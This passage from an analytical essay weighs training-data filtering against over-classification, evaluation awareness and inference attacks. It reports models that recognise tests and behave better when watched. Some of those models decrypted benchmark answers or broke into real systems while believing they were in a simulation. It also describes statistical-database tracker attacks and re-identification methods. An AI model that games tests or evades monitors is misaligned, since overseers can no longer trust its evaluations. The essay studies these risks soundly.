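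These experiments provide little evidence about how a capable agent would behave. The models chose between two written options and took no actions, and they were too small for long tasks or tool use. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the researchers could not repeat runs to see how much of the difference was due to chance. They also found that good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general.

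### Tests that a model recognizes

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but the results mean little if the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people change their behavior when they know researchers are watching. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability, or pretend to share its developers' aims, to get released or to avoid further training. It would have no opportunity to do this if it couldn't recognize tests.

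What a model has read about testing can affect its results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on standard tests without mentioning that they might be under evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) credits this finding to Deckenbach and colleagues. The finding is the best argument for filtering out such text, since a model that has never read about safety tests should give more accurate results. Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from one model's training data, but they measured the model's choices, not its ability to recognize a test.

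Models have become much better at recognizing tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, the testing organization Apollo Research found early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that it could learn little about their alignment without substantial further work. In a web-search test of 1,266 questions, the same model twice worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, and tried to 16 more times. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

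The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published some of the highest figures in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), also reports that some properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

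A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that such thoughts affected behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model's good results in those audits are inflated.

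In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

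*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its results considerably if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behavior. If so, hiding the purpose of a test matters more than hiding its existence.

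Filtering could keep published tests and descriptions of their methods out of a model's weights, but a model can also recognize a test from its context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work that used a model's internal predictions to distinguish tests from real use before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that the prompt itself reveals that it is a test. Even without having read about safety testing, a capable model can notice that a company's emails are oddly short or that a password has been left in plain sight.

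Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. A much higher rate in the tests suggests they look artificial. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic instead aims for Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Under its guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. This would also help when the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. However, this approach relies on training the model's dispositions, and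 developers have to check those dispositions with tests that the model may recognize.

### The knowledge that safety research needs

The same knowledge makes a model useful for safety research. Hubinger thought one way a proposal could reduce the risk from AI was to produce a system powerful enough to help with later alignment research. A STEM AI might help with the mathematics, but it couldn't judge whether a system is manipulating someone. A model that had never read about deception or evaluation would be a poor choice for designing a test of either.

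Developers already depend on such help. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the software for the models' own evaluations. It describes this as a danger because a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to catch it. Withholding knowledge of testing would reduce that danger, but people would have to do the work themselves or use another model that has the knowledge.

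A developer could keep two versions of a model, an ignorant one for the public and an informed one for its safety researchers. Removable modules would make this convenient. But the informed version would work inside the company with access to its tests, so its behavior matters most, and good results from the ignorant version would be little evidence of how the informed one behaves. The developer could instead give the ignorant version safety papers in its context when it needs them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions using an abstract, but nobody has shown that a filtered model can do research this way.

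A narrower forget domain would remove less useful knowledge. Tice and colleagues suggest keeping most writing about AI, adding good examples, and filtering out only especially harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. The model could still explain what deception is and why people worry about it. It would know less about how its developers look for deception, although it might learn that from a web search or from the tests themselves.

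## Over-classification: withholding too much

A filter that removes descriptions of safety tests will also remove some harmless writing about AI, just as a filter for virology removes some ordinary medicine. Governments have long made a similar mistake by classifying harmless documents. The US Navy kept a Second World War report called "Shark Attacks on Human Beings" classified until 1958, when a congressional subcommittee asked whether it needed to be secret. The report described 69 attacks, some of which newspapers had already covered, and included a 1916 article from a museum magazine about sharks near New York.

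Goitein's *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023) lists seven official reviews between 1956 and 1997, all of which found that the US government classified too much. The government almost never adopted their recommendations. Goitein, a director at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, gave this testimony to a US Senate committee.

### Why officials mark too much

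Goitein blames over-classification on broad discretion and lopsided incentives. An official who fails to protect information that turns out to be sensitive can face harsh penalties, but Goitein says nobody has ever suffered serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. Agencies have no way to find out which employees do this.

A simple rule for weighing the two mistakes shows the effect of these incentives. If *p* is the probability that a document is sensitive, an official who wants to keep her expected losses low should mark it whenever

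*p* · (cost of leaving a secret unmarked) > (1 − *p*) · (cost of marking a harmless document)

If both mistakes are equally bad for her, she should mark only documents that are more likely sensitive than not. If leaving a secret unmarked is 99 times as bad for her as over-marking, she should mark anything with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive. If over-marking has no consequences for her, her best choice is to mark every document with any chance of being sensitive, even though this harms her colleagues and the public.

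Careful decisions also take time. According to *A Proposal to Reduce Government* (2015), an official with many documents and little time has a reason to err toward secrecy. *Rethinking Classification*, part of the bipartisan Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, found that officials tended to classify "more by rote than by reason" and gave less weight to the drawbacks of secrecy than to its benefits.

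Some over-classification is deliberate. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if releasing them might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

The National Interest's *To Keep Top Secrets Secret, We Need Fewer of Them* rejects the usual account of incentives and argues that effective security organizations have strong reasons not to over-classify. That may be true of an organization, which works badly if its staff can't share information, but an employee who classifies one more page suffers almost none of the resulting harm.

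Most classification markings are copied from earlier ones. An original classification is a new decision by one of a small number of authorized officials that some information needs protection. A derivative classification is the marking that anyone with a clearance applies when they quote, summarize or reuse that information. The *2017 Report to the President* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the US classification system, counts 58,501 original decisions that year and more than 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The derivative figure is an estimate that ISOO has trouble verifying, and many of the copies come from decisions made in earlier years, but the ratio still gives an idea of how far one bad decision can spread.

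Agencies write guides to help staff apply markings correctly, but many are poor. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports faults in eight of nine guides checked. At one agency, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew their guide existed. The inspectors also read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34%, most often a missing list of sources. Without that list, it is hard to trace a copied marking back to the decision behind it, though a missing list doesn't mean the document is over-classified.

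### How much is wrongly marked

Officials' estimates of over-classification are high but vary a lot. Goitein cites a 1970 Defense Department task force that thought the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. Rodney McDaniel, who worked on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, believed that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Carol Haave, a senior defense official under George W. Bush, put over-classification at 50%. These estimates are the impressions of experienced people and were not calculated from a random sample of documents.

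Anyone can ask an agency to declassify a document and, if it refuses, eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. In 2017 the panel released 58% of the documents in full and 35% in part, and upheld the agency's decision in full for only 7%, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the blog of a group that campaigns for open records. In fiscal year 2024 the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and 6 in part.

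By contrast, challenges from inside the system mostly failed. Staff with access to classified information can formally dispute a marking, and in 2017 reviewers upheld 88% of the 721 disputed markings.

Neither set of documents is representative. People choose which refusals to appeal, and the appealed documents are often old. The 2024 appeals included papers on Laos from 1961 and on the 1991 Gulf War, which may have deserved protection when officials wrote them. Of the internal challenges, 677 came from the Defense Department and only three from the six main intelligence agencies. The true share of wrong markings could be anywhere between the two results.

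The total volume and cost are also uncertain. In 2017 the government spent $18.39 billion on classification and private contractors spent another $1.49 billion. That money paid for background checks, physical security and secure computers for all secrets, not only over-classified ones. ISOO then stopped publishing these totals. In its report for 2024, it described the cost data as too erratic to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO can't tell whether spending changed or only the accounting did.

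Better totals would still not show whether the classification was justified. FAS (2018), a science policy group, observes that changes in the volume of classification "say nothing about its quality or legitimacy".

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation" and had kept agencies from sharing information. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. It required inspectors general to review how their agencies classified information, and it let agencies consider accurate marking when awarding cash bonuses. But Goitein's account of the incentives, written 13 years later, suggests that the Act did not remove them.

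The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still treats over-classification as a priority. The board, which advises the president and Congress, wants the government to release some of the 9/11 Commission's records, including a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts. These have stayed classified for more than two decades, against the commission's stated wishes.

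### Respect for real secrets

Over-classification may also make real secrets less safe. Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart wrote in 1971 that when everything is classified, nothing is. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* likewise argues that the government could protect its secrets more effectively if it had fewer of them.

One reason is that people who often see trivial information marked secret stop taking the marking seriously and cut corners. Another is that ordinary work comes to require classified documents, so agencies have to give access to more people, any of whom might leak. The commission found that loyal officials almost routinely leaked classified information during policy disputes. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since officials also leak to win those disputes.

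This problem has no exact counterpart in data filtering, because a model can't grow careless about documents it was never trained on. But its users may lose patience with safeguards. If an assistant keeps refusing a microbiologist's harmless questions, she may start to disguise them, which makes her look more like an attacker, or switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

### The same lopsided costs in a data filter

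Developers who filter training data also worry more about missing a dangerous paper than about removing a harmless one. The model may learn from a dangerous paper that the filter missed, and a tester or an attacker may find out, but probably nobody will notice that a harmless paper was removed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered in *Deep Ignorance* for this reason.

Under the rule for officials, their classifier's usual threshold of 0.0105 amounts to treating a missed document as about 94 times as bad as a wrongly removed one, provided the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Unlike officials, developers lose customers if over-filtering makes a model noticeably worse, which gives them an incentive to avoid it, though this protects popular subjects better than obscure ones.

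When hazardous text is rare, most of what even an accurate filter removes is harmless. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the result for a million documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original data | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
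| Left for training | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 removed documents, 9,990 (about 91%) are harmless, so the filter's precision, the share of removals that are hazardous, is only 9%. To raise precision to 50%, the developer would need a filter that wrongly flags only about 1 in 1,000 harmless documents.

A virology filter that wrongly removes 1% of the harmless text seldom removes recipes or football reports. If the million documents include 20,000 on ordinary medicine and microbiology, and nearly all the mistakes are among them, the model loses about half of the text on those subjects. The same 1% loss would hardly matter if the mistakes were random.

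A second filter can greatly reduce the number of harmless documents removed. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and checks only the 10,940 documents the first filter flagged. It would flag about 900 hazardous documents and 100 harmless ones, so if only those were removed, 10% of the removals would be harmless. But the number of hazardous documents left in the training data would rise from 50 to about 97. In practice, the two filters tend to misclassify the same documents, so the gain would be smaller.

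### Strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with and without a second check. Their strong filter had no second check, so it removed every document that the keyword list flagged. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design in a similar way. The Moynihan Commission explains that such information is "born classified", without any official having to decide that it is sensitive.

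In the text for the last phase of training, the strong filter removed every document that a keyword list flagged, which was 9.36% of all documents. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of all documents. The classifier therefore cleared 47% of the flagged documents, even at a threshold that favored removal.

The extra removals made little difference to safety. The two filtered models scored within three percentage points of each other on the two strict tests of biothreat knowledge, and neither scored lower on both. But the comparison covers only the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens. For the first 500 billion, both models trained on text filtered by the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much harmless text a second check could have saved in that earlier stage.

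With the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see about as much scientific text. They found no loss in unrelated abilities, but a filter that makes its mistakes mostly on biology text is more likely to harm abilities related to biology.

### Losses in neighboring subjects

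Rathi and Radford looked for this kind of harm because they wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. They trained 521-million-parameter models on text with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. When document and token filtering weakened the models equally on medicine, token filtering weakened them less on biology. In their largest models, token filtering lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions only slightly, which they describe as no noticeable degradation.

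These results depend on where the researchers drew the line between medicine and biology. They counted exams in anatomy, virology and medical genetics as medicine, so they treated a lower score in those subjects as a success rather than a side effect. They also removed medical papers and unrelated tokens from the biology text they used for testing. This makes the measurement cleaner, but real biology papers often discuss disease. Someone who studies animal viruses would probably notice a bigger loss than the researchers measured.

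The results for RMU and REX showed that removing knowledge after training can cause larger losses in subjects near the boundary. Students, doctors and security staff need these subjects.

### Missing knowledge and blocked answers

A legitimate user can fail to get an answer because the model never learned it, or because the developer blocks it. These are different harms, and researchers can learn little about one by studying the other.

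When a model lacks knowledge, the user may get no warning. Rathi and Radford asked their models health questions that people often search for online and had another model grade the answers. Models with token filtering were ten times less correct than the unfiltered model and four times less coherent and relevant. Some users will believe a wrong answer, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. A developer can reduce this harm by training the filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject.

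When the developer blocks an answer, the model still has the knowledge. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most recent models have safeguards of this kind, which restrict biological research queries that people could misuse. In September 2026 the company disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them.

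Anthropic said that intent was hard to judge in such cases and that state actors of concern routinely evaded its access controls. It concluded that it would need account and institutional information to verify that users are legitimate. Such checks could mean fewer refusals for honest researchers, but they would favor people at recognized institutions.

There is little public evidence on how many legitimate researchers the 2026 safeguards block, in biology or in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both look for software flaws. But malicious requests are probably even rarer than dangerous documents. Suppose 10 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 10 malicious requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Many would come from virologists and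 security professionals, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's.

When a classifier wrongly refuses a request, users notice and complain, and the developer can then adjust the classifier or exempt vetted customers. Saltzer and Schroeder argued long ago that people soon report a permission they lack. Users are less likely to report missing knowledge, because someone who gets a vague answer can't tell that a filter removed the relevant paper from the training data two years earlier.

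### Getting information back

Governments correct over-classification by declassifying documents, but slowly. US rules call for automatic declassification after 25 years, though Goitein says several agencies may each review the same document first. In 2017, agencies reviewed about 84 million pages under this program and released 55% of them.

The appeals panel is even slower. It had 1,217 appeals waiting in 2018 and about 1,200 in 2024. That year it decided 14, closed 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

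Agencies now use AI to speed up declassification. ISOO reports that the State Department had used it to review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024. The base-rate problem applies in reverse. If only a few of the old cables still contain secrets, a tool can be right about nearly all the cables and still release most of the secrets.

Nobody can declassify a filtered model this way, because it never contained the withheld information. The developer has to keep the removed documents, train the model on the ones it wants to restore and test the new version. The computing can be cheap, because the developer would use much the same fine-tuning as the $50 attack that restored part of the *Deep Ignorance* models' missing knowledge. When over-filtering in an open-weight model is easier for the developer to correct, the filter is also easier for an attacker to undo.

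Putting the missing papers in the model's context or in a searchable database avoids more training, but doesn't give the model broad familiarity with the subject. Removing less of the harmless text in the first place is better, either by using a classifier along with a keyword list or by filtering tokens instead of documents. But both methods need a good classifier, and neither helps if the developer discovers a mistake after training.

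Removable modules, such as those in GRAM, come closest to declassification. If a filter wrongly labels a harmless paper as virology, much of what the model learns from it is stored in the virology module, which the developer can later switch on. But the developer has to choose the module's subject before training and can't release the harmless parts of virology without releasing the rest.

The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* proposed that secrets should expire after ten years unless an agency certified that they still needed protection. AI developers could review their filters in a similar way, and much more often. They have to filter the data again whenever they train a new model from scratch, so they can first check a sample of what the last filter removed and drop the keywords that caught mostly harmless text.

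## Aggregation and inference: working out what was withheld

A filter can remove far too much and still fail to protect a secret, because people and models can sometimes work out the missing information from what is left. Suppose a company keeps individual salaries confidential but publishes totals. Its 12 employees earn $720,000 between them, and the 11 men earn $665,000. Anyone can subtract to find that the only woman earns $55,000.

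The subtraction is an example of inference, while the pair of totals is an example of aggregation because the company could safely publish either one but not both. The two problems usually occur together, though a collection can be sensitive even when no inference is needed. For example, a list of all an army's bases is more useful to an enemy than the address of one.

### One salary in a database

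Database designers tried to prevent such subtractions by refusing questions about very small groups. That doesn't protect the woman in the example, because neither 12 employees nor 11 men is a small group. So they also refused questions about groups that included nearly everyone. In a database with *n* records, users could ask only about groups of at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* people.

In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that this rule fails too. Their example is an invented university department with 12 employees, and *k* is 2. Someone knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The database refuses questions about Dodd alone or about the other 11 people, but it answers these:

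| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two groups cover everyone once, for a total of $194,000. The last two cover everyone once and Dodd twice, for a total of $209,000. The difference of $15,000 is her salary. Subtracting the first row from the third would be quicker here, but the longer method also works for a forbidden group that contains both men and women. In general,

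*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone)

Here *q* is a count or a total, *C* is the small group that the database blocks queries about, and *T* is the tracker, a group that divides the database in two (the men, in the example). Any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people can serve as the tracker, and the same tracker then works for every small group in the database.

Stricter limits didn't help much. With *k* set to 4, the database answers only queries about groups of four to eight people, and no single tracker of this kind exists. Denning and colleagues instead used a pair of groups, one inside the other, to find that Dodd had given $50 to political causes. The database refused queries about more than half of all group sizes, which made it much less useful for statistics, and it still didn't protect her.

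Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Jan Schlörer, who found that when people are spread evenly over the categories, often more than 99% of the possible groups can be used as trackers. A database of more varied people is more useful to researchers but also more likely to have a tracker.

They concluded that a designer can't offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses. The alternative is to make the answers slightly wrong. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer discuss protecting individuals this way, by adding noise to the data. Suppose the database adds a random error of up to $3,000 to each total in the table. Each total is then off by less than 4%, but the four errors together could reach $12,000, so Dodd's salary could be anything from $3,000 to $27,000. This works only if users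 can't average the errors away by asking the same question many times.

Data filtering has the same weakness as the original rule. A filter checks each document separately, just as the database checked each question separately, and neither accounts for what someone can learn by combining permitted items.

### When someone else publishes the other half

Limits on questions also depend on one organization controlling all the relevant data. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) compared medical records that left out patients' names with a separate voter list that included names. Both gave each person's postcode, birth date and sex, so she could match them and attach names to diagnoses and medications. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, one of the first people she identified was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

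Three ordinary facts are enough because they combine in so many ways. Sweeney's voter list covered five postcodes, two sexes and birth dates over about 100 years, which makes 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. If the voters were scattered over these combinations at random, the chance that a given voter shared hers with nobody else would be

(1 − 1/365,000)^54,804 ≈ 0.86

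Real populations are less evenly spread, but Sweeney's national estimate was similar. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, she used 1990 census data to find that postcode, sex and birth date were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% for postcodes. Even at 63%, most people can be identified from facts that few of them would consider secret.

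Whoever released the medical records couldn't control the voter list. They could have given only the county and year of birth, which would have protected patients better but made the records less useful for research. Similarly, an AI developer can filter its own training data but can't control what information a user brings to the finished model.

### Classifying a collection

Under Obama's 2009 order, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must meet the usual standards for classification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy once told its classifiers to pay more attention to whether such compilations needed protection.

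*Classification of Compilations of Information* (1992) criticizes the practice, arguing that if the items are public, an adversary can make the same compilation. It recommends the rule in the Department of Energy's guides, which forbid dividing classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. At least one piece must be withheld. In the payroll example, the company would have to withhold either the total for everyone or the total for the men.

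It can be hard to say at what size a collection becomes sensitive. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. An official has to decide whether to classify a list of 23 silos, or 498, or 499. Some guides tell staff to classify a list once it is "substantially complete", so each of them has to choose a number.

The 1992 work also argues that unclassified items do no damage however many are combined, because each does none by definition and a sum of zeros is zero. This is mistaken because items that are harmless separately can do damage together. Each payroll total reveals nothing about the woman's salary by itself, but the two together reveal it exactly. The practical argument is better. In the 1970s the Defense Department classified an index of unclassified report titles because it showed where military research was heading. A federal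 court ordered the department to release the unclassified entries. Since that included every title, the department gave up and released the whole index.

The same work makes an exception for compilations that an expert has added something to. If a specialist picks the 20 papers that matter out of 20,000, the selection is new information, and an adversary without the same expertise couldn't easily reproduce it.

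### The mosaic theory

Government lawyers use a broader version of the argument when someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act. Under what they call the mosaic theory, an agency may withhold an item that is harmless on its own because an enemy could combine it with others. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the theory in 2005. In his abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepts that the theory is essentially valid but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove.

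An agency that makes the mosaic argument doesn't have to say what other information the enemy has, or what the pieces would reveal together. Pozen told WNYC Studios that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything". In his worst example, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public without considering what each one might reveal. The court accepted this while admitting that it could not see the mosaic.

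When Pozen spoke, he knew of only one case under the Act in which the theory had failed. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants that it didn't have to disclose to the target immediately. The government argued that adversaries could use the figures to adapt. The judge examined that claim independently, found it too weak and ordered the release. Pozen thought other courts should also check agencies' reasoning, while deferring to them on plausible threats. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, likewise considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

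A developer could use the same argument to remove almost any text about biology. As one of Casper's readers pointed out, a model might learn to advise on biological weapons from ordinary textbooks, so every textbook could be a piece of the mosaic. But developers, unlike judges, can test the claim by training one small model with the suspect textbooks and another without them, then measuring whether the first is better at the withheld subject. If it isn't, they have little reason to remove the books.

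### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s the US government ran an experiment to find out how much of its most closely guarded knowledge people could reconstruct from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that gets government documents declassified, has published what is known about it. Officials worried about how many more countries might acquire nuclear weapons, and called the next one the Nth country. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs such weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to play that country.

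David Dobson and David Pipkorn had to produce a credible design using only unclassified publications. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory let them use its computers but kept them away from classified material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's visible reaction could give them a hint.

The laboratory had expected the project to take a year, but it took three, ending in spring 1967. The work amounted to about three years of one person's time. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies, and they learned only after the last briefing that experts thought the design would have worked.

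The result shows that capable outsiders could work out the design despite the secrecy, but not that anyone could have. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, said the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhD graduates. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible, and they could read two decades of later research on related subjects.

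Designing a weapon is also only part of building one. The experiment's premise was that the Nth country already had factories and skilled staff. The Archive considers access to the nuclear material the biggest barrier, and the report's estimate for a plant to make it was about $60 million. Frank also doubted that the secret could fit on a few pieces of paper. Much of what weapons designers know is tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from experienced colleagues and rarely written down. A model trained on text may therefore lack it, even without a filter.

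Like all such information, the finished design was "born classified". When the Department of Energy later released the project's report, it removed the list of publications the physicists had used, although all of them were public. The physicists had spent years finding out which publications mattered. By the standard of the 1992 work on compilations, the expertise that went into the list makes it worth protecting, even if it looks like something anyone could compile.

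### Fragments that survive a filter

Language models aggregate a great deal in training, because the same weights learn from every document. In an early example, GPT-2 learned some French even though OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from its training text. According to the company's 2019 paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Much of it was inside English sentences. Rathi and Radford quote one in which an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool.

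GPT-2 learned enough from such fragments to translate French into English, though badly. It scored 11.5 on a standard measure of translation quality, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. It did even worse when translating English into French. The model was probably using its strong English to interpret French words it had only partly learned.

This was aggregation more than inference. Each fragment contained real French, so token filtering could have caught most of it. Filtering would be less effective against clues that contain no material from the forbidden subject.

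### The city behind the distances

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws conclusions from facts spread across its training data, with none of those facts in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues measured it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) because they wanted to know whether a model could recover knowledge that its developers had censored. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five kinds of puzzle, each with an answer that no training example stated.

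In the best-known puzzle, the hidden answer was a city's identity. The researchers gave Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or direction from one of these to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. A single distance places the hidden city on a circle around the known one. A second distance narrows it to about two points, and a third usually rules one of them out. The researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

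After about 5,000 examples for each city, the researchers asked the model which city it was. It gave the right name 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also use the city's identity to answer questions about the city. When they asked which food was common there, without naming the city, and offered dishes from neighboring countries as alternatives, the model gave the right dish a probability of 57% on average.

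| Puzzle | What the training examples gave | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it was | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of flips | How biased each coin was | Inaccurate, but could often tell a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The rule, such as "add 14" | Stated most simple rules, few complicated ones |
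| Mixed functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right values |

The coin puzzle shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples could have given the answer. But the model did badly at combining several hidden answers. It beat the comparison score by only six percentage points when it had to apply one learned rule to the output of another.

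GPT-3.5 also did better on all five puzzles after training than when it was shown up to 200 examples in the prompt and couldn't reason in writing. This matters for monitoring because a model that worked something out during training leaves no written steps for a monitor to read when it uses the answer.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles that Treutlein and colleagues tried on both. The researchers still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to work out withheld information in situations that matter for safety, because real training data contains far more irrelevant text and dangerous knowledge is more complicated than the name of a city.

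### Why some clues combine and others do not

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They taught several open-weight models facts about invented people. One fact might be a person's birth year, and another might be that a second person was born in the same year. They then asked for the second person's birth year. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 possible years. When both facts were in the prompt, it was right every time.

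Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised the score only to 6%. Examples of the required reasoning didn't help much either, so Hu and colleagues think the models had trouble retrieving the facts rather than combining them.

The two experiments differ in what the training rewarded. A model that has worked out that City 50337 is Paris can predict thousands of distances better, so training pushes it toward that conclusion. Combining two facts about birth years doesn't make either one easier to learn. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, a filter is most likely to fail where many of the remaining documents depend on the same withheld fact.

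Later work found more examples of the first kind. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky, although no training example had used the word. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught GPT-4o descriptions of invented chatbots. When it later saw typical answers from one of these chatbots, it could identify the chatbot in at least some cases.

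Not all of this is reasoning in the usual sense. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* traces many such results to a constant shift that fine-tuning adds to a model's activations, which pushes the model toward a general idea such as risk. Such a shift could explain why a model describes itself as risky, but it would be a poor way to reconstruct a laboratory method with many separate steps.

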